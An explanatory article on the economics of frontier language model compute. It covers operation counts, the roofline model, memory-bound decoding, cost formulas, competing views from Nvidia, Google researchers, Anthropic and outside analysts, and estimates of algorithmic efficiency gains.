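# Whether better hardware can lower the cost of training and running frontier language models

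## What training and text generation demand of a chip

A large language model predicts how a text continues. Most of it consists of numbers called parameters, or weights, and the largest openly published models have more than a trillion of them. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text. Running the trained model, for example to answer questions or write code, is called inference. Training and inference both run on specialized chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and tensor processing units (TPUs) from Google. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers full of these chips, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

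Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, tend to be among the most expensive to train and run. The savings from better chips depend on what the chips are doing. Training is mostly arithmetic. When a model writes text, however, the chips often spend most of their time fetching numbers from memory, and faster calculation does not speed that up.

### Counting the operations

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) describes the usual design. The program replaces each token with a list of several thousand numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers (32 to 160 in Press's examples), and converts the last list into a probability for every token that could come next. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. Nearly all the computation in a forward pass is matrix multiplication, in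 which the program multiplies each token's numbers by the model's weights and adds up the products.

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a forward pass requires about 2 operations per parameter per token. Engineers call one such operation a FLOP, for floating-point operation. A FLOP is a unit of work, while FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip does per second, is a unit of speed. The two are easy to confuse because chip makers and researchers often write "FLOPS" for either.

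Training adds a backward pass. After the forward pass the program compares the predicted probabilities with the token that really came next. It then goes back through the layers to work out how a small change in each weight would have changed the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The measure of that effect is a gradient. Every layer needs two gradients: one for its own weights, and one for its inputs, from which the layer before it can compute its gradients in turn. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook by engineers at Google DeepMind, writes this out for a single layer. If the layer multiplies its inputs A by its weights B to give C, and G is the gradient at C, then the gradient for the weights is AᵀG and the gradient for the inputs is GBᵀ. Both are matrix multiplications of the same size as the original one. So the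 backward pass costs 4 operations per parameter per token where the forward pass costs 2, and together they cost 6. For a model with N parameters and a training text of D tokens:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made this estimate familiar, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still calls 2 operations forward and 4 backward the usual convention. Figures from different sources may not be directly comparable, because some count operations differently. Press, for example, counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves every figure.

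The operation count depends on how many parameters process each token, so N in the formula counts only these active parameters. In a dense model, every parameter is active, but many recent models use only some of their weights on each token. In a mixture of experts, many layers each have a set of parallel weight blocks, called experts, and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion total parameters but only 37 billion active parameters per token. The total parameters still have to fit in memory.

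*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed counts for checking the rule, based on training with sequences of 4,096 tokens. It reports 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3, where the rule gives 222 billion (6 × 37 billion). For a dense model with 405 billion parameters, it reports 2,448 billion and the rule gives 2,430 billion. For a dense model with 72 billion parameters, it reports 394 billion and the rule gives 432 billion. The rule's estimates are all within about 11 percent of the reported counts, which is accurate enough for most cost questions.

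Its main omission is attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more work per token as the text gets longer, while the work on the weights stays the same. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the ratio of attention operations to weight operations at T/8W for a typical layer, where T is the number of tokens in the sequence and W is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. With W around 8,000, attention takes as many operations as the weights only at about 64,000 tokens. That count includes comparisons with later tokens, which language models do not use. Software that skips them halves the attention work, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, assumes in its derivation. The omission is small for ordinary pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, but not for very long documents.

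Real runs can also do more arithmetic than the formula counts. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model calculates that keeping them all would take 84 terabytes of memory for a model with 64 layers that processes 4 million tokens at a time. Developers commonly discard some of these results and recompute them when the backward pass reaches them. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the total from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8.

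DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. NVIDIA lists the H100, a widely used AI chip, at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, but only for matrices with zeros in a particular regular pattern. The peak for ordinary matrices is half that, about 989 trillion FLOP/s. A single H100 running at that peak without pause would need about 300 years to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

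### Prefill, decode and the memory beside the chip

A chip can only compute on numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. The weights of a large model do not fit in the small, fast memory on the chip, so they are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies mounted next to the processor. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM and can read from it at 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), a rate called its memory bandwidth.

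A model answers a request in two phases. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares the first phase, prefill, to training, since the chip processes all the prompt's tokens at the same time. It can do so because the whole prompt is available from the start, as a training text is. Press points out that training scores the prediction at every position, so one pass over a text of n tokens yields n predictions to learn from. Otherwise, the developer would have to run a separate pass for every token, which would be prohibitively expensive.

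In the second phase, decode, the model generates its answer. The program cannot start on the tenth token until it has chosen the ninth, because the ninth is part of the input. So it makes a separate forward pass for each new token, and each pass uses the weights again.

Attention complicates decode further. Each new token needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token before it. Recomputing them at each step would mean repeating most of the prefill, so the program stores them in a KV cache. Prefill fills the cache, and each decode step reads it and adds one entry. This saves a large amount of arithmetic but adds memory traffic. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 KB per token of context, and Qwen-2.5 72B, a dense model, stores about 328 KB. At a context of 100,000 tokens, the cache for one conversation is 7 GB for DeepSeek-V3 and 33 GB for Qwen,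 and with ordinary attention the chip reads all of it for every token it generates.

### The roofline model

How long a step takes, then, depends on two speeds. Computer architects combine them in the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed for the multicore processors of the time. Expressed in seconds, it is a lower bound:

time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

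The bound is the larger of the two times rather than their sum because a chip can usually compute and read memory at once, for instance by loading the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer. Even with no overlap, the sum is at most twice the larger time (How To Scale Your Model, *All About Rooflines*). A workload is compute-bound if arithmetic takes longer and bandwidth-bound if reading takes longer.

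Whether a chip's arithmetic speed or its memory bandwidth limits a workload depends on the workload's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it does for each byte it reads from memory. The chip has a corresponding ratio, its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. For the H100, that is 989 trillion FLOP/s divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. A workload whose intensity is above the chip's ratio is compute-bound. If its intensity is lower, the chip reads data too slowly to keep its arithmetic units busy.

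Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors, the Opteron X2 and its successor, the X4. The X4 could do slightly more than four times as many operations per second, but it used the same memory channels and so had the same peak bandwidth. The threshold therefore rose from 1.0 operations per byte to 4.4. A program with an intensity below 1.0 gained nothing from the extra arithmetic speed, and a program needed an intensity of at least 4.4 to get the full benefit.

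Suppose a language model's weights take 2 bytes each and the chip processes B tokens in the same step. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for 2 operations on each token. The arithmetic intensity is therefore 2B operations ÷ 2 bytes, or B operations per byte, which is roughly the number of tokens that share one reading of the weights.

In pretraining that number is large. All About Rooflines gives the example of a batch of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, spread over 128 GPUs, which leaves about 16,000 tokens per chip. The true intensity is lower, because each layer's inputs and outputs also travel to and from memory, but for a large model it is still in the thousands, far above 295. Prefill is similar when the prompt is reasonably long. A prompt of 8,000 tokens lets the chip use each weight it reads 8,000 times.

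Decode for a single conversation has B = 1. The chip reads every weight that the token needs and does two operations with it, which gives an intensity of 1 operation per byte on hardware that needs 295. Gschwind's *AI: It's All About Inference Now* likewise puts the low end for language model inference at 1.0 operations per byte or less. Operators raise the intensity by generating tokens for many conversations in the same step, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. Each conversation still has its own KV cache, as imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* points out. A mixture of experts lowers the intensity, because tokens are spread over many experts and each weight that the chip reads is used for fewer tokens.

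Epoch AI has analyzed both phases for a current system, the open model Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. For a hundred users, its formulas give about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 1 millisecond of memory traffic for prefill. Generating the hundred answers takes about 920 milliseconds of memory traffic and at most 50 milliseconds of arithmetic. These are theoretical times at peak speeds, but the gap in each phase is so wide that the details hardly affect the conclusion that arithmetic limits prefill and memory traffic limits generation.

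Pretraining and prefill are usually compute-bound, and decode is usually bandwidth-bound, but a very short prompt can make prefill bandwidth-bound, and a very large batch can make decode compute-bound. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, mixes the two kinds of work because the model has to generate answers (rollouts) before it can learn from them.

### From seconds to dollars

A developer who rents chips pays for time. In a 2026 lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, used a round figure of $2 per GPU per hour, which is about 0.056 cents per second. The cost of a piece of work is the chip time it takes multiplied by that price. For compute-bound work:

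cost = operations ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization) × price per chip-second

and for bandwidth-bound work:

cost = bytes read ÷ achieved bandwidth × price per chip-second

Utilization is the share of peak FLOP/s that a workload achieves. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for each other, the network and software. Achieved bandwidth falls short of the listed figure for similar reasons. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model, the best fit was 65 percent of peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of peak memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data, so it understates the bandwidth the memory itself achieves.

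The training of DeepSeek-V3 illustrates the compute-bound formula. The model has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Press cites reported totals of 2.8 million GPU-hours and $5.6 million, which implies $2 per GPU-hour. Dividing the operations by the GPU time gives about 330 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is the formula's product of peak speed and utilization. If DeepSeek had achieved twice that speed at the same hourly price, through a better chip or better use of the same one, the run would have cost half as much.

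Faster arithmetic speeds up decode much less. A dense model of 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each has 140 GB of weights. At batch size one, the chip must read all the weights for each new token, which takes about 42 milliseconds at the H100's bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, or 24 tokens per second. The arithmetic for that token, 140 billion operations, takes an H100 about 0.14 milliseconds. A chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would still need 42 milliseconds per token, while a chip with twice the bandwidth would need 21. In practice the model would need at least two H100s, because each has only 80 GB of memory. Two chips that each read half the weights take half the time at twice the hourly price, so the cost per token is the same.

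At $2 per hour and peak speeds, generating a million tokens this way costs about $23. Processing a million prompt tokens during prefill costs about 8 cents, although each token takes the same 2 operations per parameter. Generation costs 295 times as much, matching the H100's 295 operations per byte, because at batch size one the chip uses only 1/295 of its arithmetic speed.

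## Four positions on what hardware can do

Under the two cost formulas, a developer can save money by paying less for each chip-second, by getting more arithmetic or memory traffic out of it, or by needing less of both. Chip makers, computer architects, AI developers and outside analysts disagree about which of these matters most, and some doubt that any of the three will make frontier models cheap. Most hold one of four positions.

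### Faster systems are the best way to save

Nvidia argues that each new generation of chips cuts the cost of a token many times over, so customers save most by buying the fastest systems. Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for large cloud data centers and high-performance computing, made the case in a talk that Andy730 published in Chinese as *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck*. Buck said that a cheaper GPU or network reduces the cost of only one small part of a huge data center. If a rack of chips becomes 10 to 30 times faster, the cost of the whole data center is spread over that many more tokens.

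Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues in RCR Wireless' *Agents, inference and token economics* that the wrong architecture is a bad deal even if it is free. Suppose, for illustration, that GPUs account for half the cost of running a data center. Free GPUs would cut the cost per token by 50 percent. GPUs that were twice the price but produced ten times as many tokens would raise the total cost by half, but cut the cost per token by 85 percent.

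Limits on electricity strengthen the argument. An operator that cannot get more power can only sell more tokens by producing more with each megawatt, and cheap, slow chips use power that faster ones could turn into more tokens. Buck therefore treats tokens per megawatt as the key measure of a new hardware generation. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Wants Everyone To Rethink AI TCO* reports that Nvidia also wants customers to compare systems by the full cost of each token delivered instead of by FLOP/s per dollar. That is reasonable advice for decode, which can leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

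Nvidia sells these systems, and customers who accept the argument may worry less about the price. Nvidia also made many of the measurements behind it. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), the company's blog post on its newest system, Vera Rubin, describes the results as early and still awaiting review by SemiAnalysis, the research firm that designed the test workload.

### Chip makers are working on the wrong bottleneck

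Ma and Patterson, both at Google, think that more FLOP/s will not make decode cheap. David Patterson is also one of the three people who proposed the roofline model, and the argument follows from it. Decode spends most of its time reading memory, while chip makers have mainly added arithmetic. From 2012 to 2022 the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth only 17-fold. The arithmetic intensity that a program needs to keep such a chip busy therefore rose nearly fivefold. (Language models use shorter numbers, so the exact ratio does not carry over to them.)

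Ma and Patterson attribute part of the mismatch to how companies have developed these chips. Inference chips have historically been scaled-down versions of training systems, with less memory or lower performance, and nobody has yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language model inference. Existing designs therefore suit prefill much better than decode.

The networks between chips have a similar problem. A large model has to run on many chips, which exchange data throughout each forward pass. Engineers designed the networks for high bandwidth, the amount of data carried per second, because the messages in training are large. Messages in decode are often small and frequent, and the delay before each one arrives matters more than bandwidth.

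Changes in the models add to the demands on memory. Mixtures of experts have more weights to store, reasoning models generate long sequences of intermediate tokens before they answer, and longer contexts enlarge the KV cache. The only trend Ma and Patterson list that mainly requires more arithmetic is diffusion, in which a model generates all its tokens at once and then refines them in several passes.

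Ma and Patterson criticize what the industry builds but are fairly optimistic about what hardware could do. They recommend work on stacked flash memory, processors next to or underneath the memory, and faster-responding networks. These are research directions, so the argument that current chips fit decode badly is better supported than any estimate of what the alternatives would save. Google also has a commercial interest here because it designs TPUs that compete with Nvidia's GPUs, although Ma and Patterson criticize both.

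### Needing fewer operations matters more

A training method that reaches the same result with half the operations saves as much as a chip that is twice as fast at the same hourly price, and it works on chips the developer already has.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has given this view its most prominent recent support. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically estimated more. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million, so a method that halved the operations would save about $85 million.

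This is consistent with the rule of 6 operations per active parameter per token. The rule does not give the model size or amount of text needed to reach a given level of capability, and better methods can reduce both. Better methods can also improve a model after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models scored progressively higher on Anthropic's capability index while their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, hardly changed.

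Kaplan adds, however, that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to test ideas for better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same research labor, doubling the compute for experiments would then speed up progress by about 37 percent. The exponents are assumptions, but if the model is even roughly right, cheaper hardware accounts for some of the progress that Kaplan credits to algorithms.

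Kaplan was writing about how AI companies might agree to limit the pace of development, not comparing the savings from algorithms and chips. His statement also concerns training and capabilities, so decode may not get cheaper at the same rate. For instance, a mixture of experts reduces the number of operations, but Ma and Patterson point out that it makes inference harder because it needs more memory and communication.

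Anthropic sells access to Claude, and a claim that progress comes mainly from algorithms reflects well on its research. The company has not disclosed which new algorithms each model uses or how much each contributed, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report. So outsiders cannot check how much of the gain is due to algorithms.

### Larger models and heavier use absorb the savings

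On this view, better hardware saves money, but developers spend the savings on larger models and customers spend them on more tokens, so frontier models stay expensive. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, argues that better chips lower the price of each operation, but training a given model with the same methods still takes the same number of operations, and the next frontier model will need more.

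The number can grow quickly because developers usually train larger models on more text. If D, the number of training tokens, stays at a fixed multiple k of the N active parameters, then

training operations ≈ 6 × N × kN = 6kN²

Doubling a model's active parameters quadruples the operations needed to train it. If new chips halve the price of an operation, the training run still costs twice as much as the previous one.

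Nesov responded to Kaplan's figures a day after they appeared, in a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, and Nesov thinks the largest ones probably took more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next model above Claude Fable, its current top public line, will take about five times as many operations as Claude Fable 5.0. Nesov accepts that the latest training methods may reach a given capability with about a third of the operations. But a third of Fable 5.0's operations would still be around 10²⁶ on these estimates, and a stronger model would need more. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov had expected the next model to be considerably larger before Kaplan's disclosure.

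Companies can also use better inference hardware to run better models. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects companies to serve larger flagship models on systems with a larger scale-up domain, the group of chips joined by the fastest links. A company that does this may not lower its price per token at all.

Heavier use could absorb whatever savings remain. Epoch AI, which sells neither chips nor models, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them, though it calls its estimates highly uncertain. Greater efficiency also creates demand, because some uses only become worthwhile once tokens are cheap. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of frontier models while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. It also expects those smaller models to match today's frontier models quickly, so a given level of capability can become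 much cheaper even if the best model does not.

### Where the positions conflict

Nvidia and Nesov can both be right, since Nvidia is talking about the cost of a token and Nesov about the cost of staying at the frontier. If the cost per token falls to a tenth and customers use twenty times as many tokens, total spending doubles. Buck does not promise that customers will spend less in total. In an interview reported in *Nvidia links AI factory economics to inference and efficiency* (Gayton, 2026), he said of AI systems that "they're not cost" and described them as productive assets that gain value and bring in revenue.

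Buck's talk even contains some evidence that growing use offsets the savings. The hourly rental price of the A100, a chip Nvidia released early in the COVID pandemic, has risen over time. If newer systems produce tokens much more cheaply, the price of old chips should fall unless demand has grown faster than the supply of new ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because A100s are also used for other kinds of work.

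Like Ma and Patterson, Nvidia rejects peak FLOP/s as a measure of how well a chip runs language models. In Nvidia's own comparison of its Hopper and Blackwell generations, the cost per token falls 35-fold while FLOP/s per dollar only doubles, so most of the claimed saving must come from something other than cheaper arithmetic. Nvidia disagrees with Ma and Patterson about whether GPUs with HBM can keep delivering such savings, or whether decode needs different memory and networks. But Nvidia is not relying only on GPUs. For customers who want very fast responses, Buck described an add-on based on chips from Groq, which designed its processors around fast on-chip memory.

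Kaplan's position is compatible with all the others, because savings from algorithms and hardware multiply. If a method needs a third as many operations and a new chip halves the price of each, compute-bound training costs a sixth as much. The disagreement is about whether algorithms or hardware have contributed more, and which is likely to contribute more in future.

How far each position holds depends on seven factual questions:

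1. How fixed is the operation count? Kaplan's position is strongest if better methods reduce the operations needed for a given capability faster than new chips reduce the price of an operation.
2. How much do better chips save in a pretraining run? Extra FLOP/s should help directly, but the saving also depends on utilization and on how much more the new chip costs per hour.
3. When does memory bandwidth limit decoding, and how far does batching help? Ma and Patterson's argument is weaker wherever operators can serve enough conversations at once to keep the arithmetic units busy.
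4. How much does a new chip generation lower the cost per token, and how much of that is due to the hardware? In NVIDIA's *Establishing cost per token infrastructure efficiency*, the company credits software alone with a large reduction on chips it had already released.
5. How much could chips and memory designed for decoding save? They would have to offer more bandwidth or capacity for the money than HBM does, and developers would have to be able to write efficient software for them.
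6. How much does reinforcement learning depend on decoding speed? If generating rollouts takes up most of the time, Ma and Patterson's argument applies to a growing part of training as well.
7. Do the savings outrun the growth of the largest models and of their use? Nvidia could be right about every token and the most capable models could still become more expensive to train and run.

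## Needing fewer operations and doing them faster

For a given model design, number of active parameters (N) and number of training tokens (D), the estimated 6 × N × D operations are fixed, and only cheaper chips can reduce the cost of training. An H100, a TPU and a laptop would all have to do the same arithmetic to train that model on that text. At most, a chip with more memory lets the developer avoid computing intermediate results twice.

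But developers want a model that can do certain things, not a particular N and D for their own sake. How many operations that takes depends on the model's design, the training text and the training method, and researchers keep improving all three.

A developer can cut costs on existing chips by doing fewer operations or by doing the same operations faster. The chip's peak speed limits the gains from the second approach. If a training run achieves 40 percent of peak FLOP/s, perfect software could make it at most 2.5 times as fast. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how few operations a given capability requires.

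The common techniques change different things:

| Technique | Operations | Bytes moved |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Fewer per token | More weights to store and, in large batches, to read |
| Sparse attention | Fewer in long texts | Fewer in long texts |
| Distillation | Fewer when running the model | Fewer when running the model |
| Better training data | Fewer in training | Fewer in training |
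| Faster matrix multiplication | Slightly fewer | Usually more |
| FlashAttention | Slightly more | Far fewer |
| Lower-precision numbers | Same | Fewer |
| Better kernels and scheduling | Same | Same or fewer |

### Doing fewer operations

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic per token that a dense model of the same total size would do, but the dense model would probably be more capable. The fair comparison is with a dense model that performs equally well, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a factor of only 2 for that saving, taken from earlier research. The saving is mainly in arithmetic. A system that generates tokens for many users at once still has to fetch all the parameters from memory, although it calculates with only the active ones for each token, as Reiner Pope explained in his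 lecture for Patel.

Sparse attention relates each token to a selection of the earlier tokens instead of all of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranks the earlier tokens with a small calculation and applies full attention to the top 2,048, which is about one in 60 in a text of 128,000 tokens. This reduces memory traffic as well as arithmetic. Pope notes that in some of DeepSeek's published designs, the amount of data that attention has to read grows with the square root of the context length, so a context 100 times as long needs 10 times as much. In short texts the gain is small because the weights account for most of the work.

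Distillation trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, which is more informative than the single token that actually came next. A student with a tenth of the teacher's active parameters needs about a tenth of the operations per token to run. Whether distillation also saves operations in training depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) leaves distilled models out of its estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason.

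Models need fewer training tokens when the data is better. Developers improve data by removing duplicates and junk and adding more text that teaches useful skills. Gundlach and colleagues found estimates of up to threefold savings from data selection, and of 1.68-fold savings from better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. They considered both too uncertain to include in their totals.

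Developers can also save operations by better balancing the number of parameters (N) against the number of training tokens (D). In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, DeepMind researchers trained a model called Chinchilla and concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at the scale of 2023's models, this change reduced the operations needed by a factor of 3.7, if developers had been following the older advice.

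All of these methods leave the matrix multiplication algorithm unchanged. The textbook algorithm multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with 8 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7, though it needs more additions. Software can treat the quarters of a large matrix as if they were single numbers and apply Strassen's method repeatedly. Applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs and automatic tests select the best ones, found a method that takes 48 for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers.

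That is a notable mathematical result, but it removes only 2 percent of the multiplications in Strassen's method, and language models rarely benefit even from Strassen's. Suppose an H100 multiplies two matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers and applies Strassen's trick once. It avoids one multiplication of 4,096 × 4,096 blocks, which would take about 0.14 milliseconds at peak speed. The original version of the trick also needs 18 additions of such blocks. If each addition is done separately, it reads two blocks from memory and writes one back, moving about 100 MB in 0.03 milliseconds. The 18 additions then take 0.54 milliseconds, almost four times as long as the multiplication they replace. Engineers can merge some of the additions into the multiplications, but this makes the work less regular, and GPUs get much of their speed from units that do ordinary matrix multiplication. Rounding errors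 also grow, which matters more with short number formats.

### Doing the same work in less time

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, does more arithmetic to avoid memory traffic, the reverse of Strassen's trick. Attention calculates a score for each pair of tokens. The usual software wrote a table of these scores to HBM, read it back to turn the scores into percentages, then wrote the percentages to HBM and read them again. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one table takes up 134 MB at 2 bytes per score, and a model needs many in every layer.

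FlashAttention instead works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip. It keeps running totals so that the result is the same, and never writes the full table to HBM. The backward pass needs the scores again, so the chip recalculates them.

Dao and colleagues measured the effect on the attention step of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on an A100. The number of operations rose 13 percent, from 66.6 billion to 75.2 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB. The step ran almost six times as fast, taking 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. In roofline terms, the arithmetic intensity rose from about 1.7 operations per byte to 17. Doing more arithmetic to reduce memory traffic saves time because chips calculate so much faster than they read memory, and it becomes more worthwhile whenever a new chip improves arithmetic speed more than memory bandwidth.

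Lower-precision formats make each operation faster without changing the number of operations. A weight stored in 8 bits takes half as long to read as one stored in 16, and an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Rounding can make the model worse, but developers now train in 8-bit and even 4-bit formats. Estimating cost from an operation count therefore requires knowing the format. In the thread that backslashN started about Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov had to guess whether the company's operations were 8-bit or 16-bit. On an H100 at equal utilization, that guess changes the estimated cost of a training run by about a factor of two.

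The remaining savings come from keeping the hardware busy. A kernel is the program that carries out one step, such as a matrix multiplication, on the chip. The engineer who writes it chooses how to cut the matrices into pieces and when to load the next piece, and a poor choice leaves the arithmetic units idle. Scheduling keeps whole data centers busy by deciding which job runs on which machine.

AlphaEvolve has had more practical effect here. Google DeepMind reported that it made an important kernel for training Gemini 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent, so the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also improved a scheduling rule, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. At Google's scale these savings are worth a lot of money, but they are far too small to make a frontier model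 cheap.

Kernels written for one chip can also run less efficiently on the next. The second version of FlashAttention reached about 230 trillion FLOP/s on an A100, or 73 percent of the chip's peak, but only 35 percent on an H100, or roughly 350 trillion FLOP/s. The H100 has units that copy data and multiply matrices in the background while other instructions run, and the older kernel made little use of them. Moving from A100s to H100s therefore made this step only 1.5 times faster, although the H100's peak is 3.2 times higher. In 2024 a third version, written for the H100, reached 740 trillion FLOP/s. That gain took both hardware and software, but comparisons of chip generations can easily credit all of it to one or the other. Moving a kernel to a TPU takes even more work, because the TPU's arithmetic units and memory are laid out differently.

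Methods that reduce the number of operations carry over to new hardware much more easily than methods that perform them faster. A training method that needs half as many tokens halves the arithmetic on an H100, a TPU or any future chip. The time saved can still vary between chips. For example, a mixture of experts saves less time on a system with slow links between its chips.

### How fast the operation count is falling

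To estimate how quickly better methods reduce the operations needed for a given capability, researchers need a measure of capability that works over several years. Single benchmarks do not last that long, because new models soon get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used the scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, on which a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

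They then related a model's capability C to its training operations F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k expresses how much additional compute helps, and b the quality of the algorithms, including the data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of LLaMA, a series of open models from Meta, on the assumption that models of one generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for the most capable models of each period, and it rose by 0.297 per year. The operations needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

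e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, the cost would drop from $170 million to about $28 million. Better chips alone would achieve the same saving only if the price of an operation fell sixfold every year.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress at all) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, since each generation of LLaMA contributed only four models. The first two generations imply savings of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the twentyfold figure because they cannot explain why extra compute seems to have helped the LLaMA 3.1 models so little.

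The same numbers give a rough split of progress between algorithms and compute. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units per year, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. To add the other 0.25, training compute would have to grow four- to fivefold a year, close to the 4.1-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. Algorithms would then account for slightly more than half of the progress, but given the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' estimate, their share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths.

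Some of this saving comes from shifting costs from training to inference. All the models that advanced the frontier in the data after October 2024 are reasoning models, which get more out of a given training run partly by generating more tokens for every question. The estimate counts only training operations, so it leaves out the extra memory traffic from decoding those tokens.

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026, in which Kaplan said that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN reports a clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms and thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he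 acknowledges that it cannot see their data.

A rough calculation supports Kaplan's view that algorithms have dominated. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A model trained with 10²⁶ had at most five times as much compute, which is worth about 0.27 units on Ho and colleagues' scale. GPT-5, released in 2025, is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and the best Claude models of 2026 are stronger still. On these figures, additional training compute explains at most about a quarter of the improvement from GPT-4 to those Claude models. But the calculation relies on the same uncertain k, and it counts everything else as algorithmic progress, including the longer answers.

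Anthropic published the pretraining loss and capability scores of its models but not how much compute went into each, so the disclosure does not yield a rate of its own. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, gives losses of 0.279 for three Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025, 0.250 for Fable 5 in June 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. Better algorithms, more compute or both could have produced that fall.

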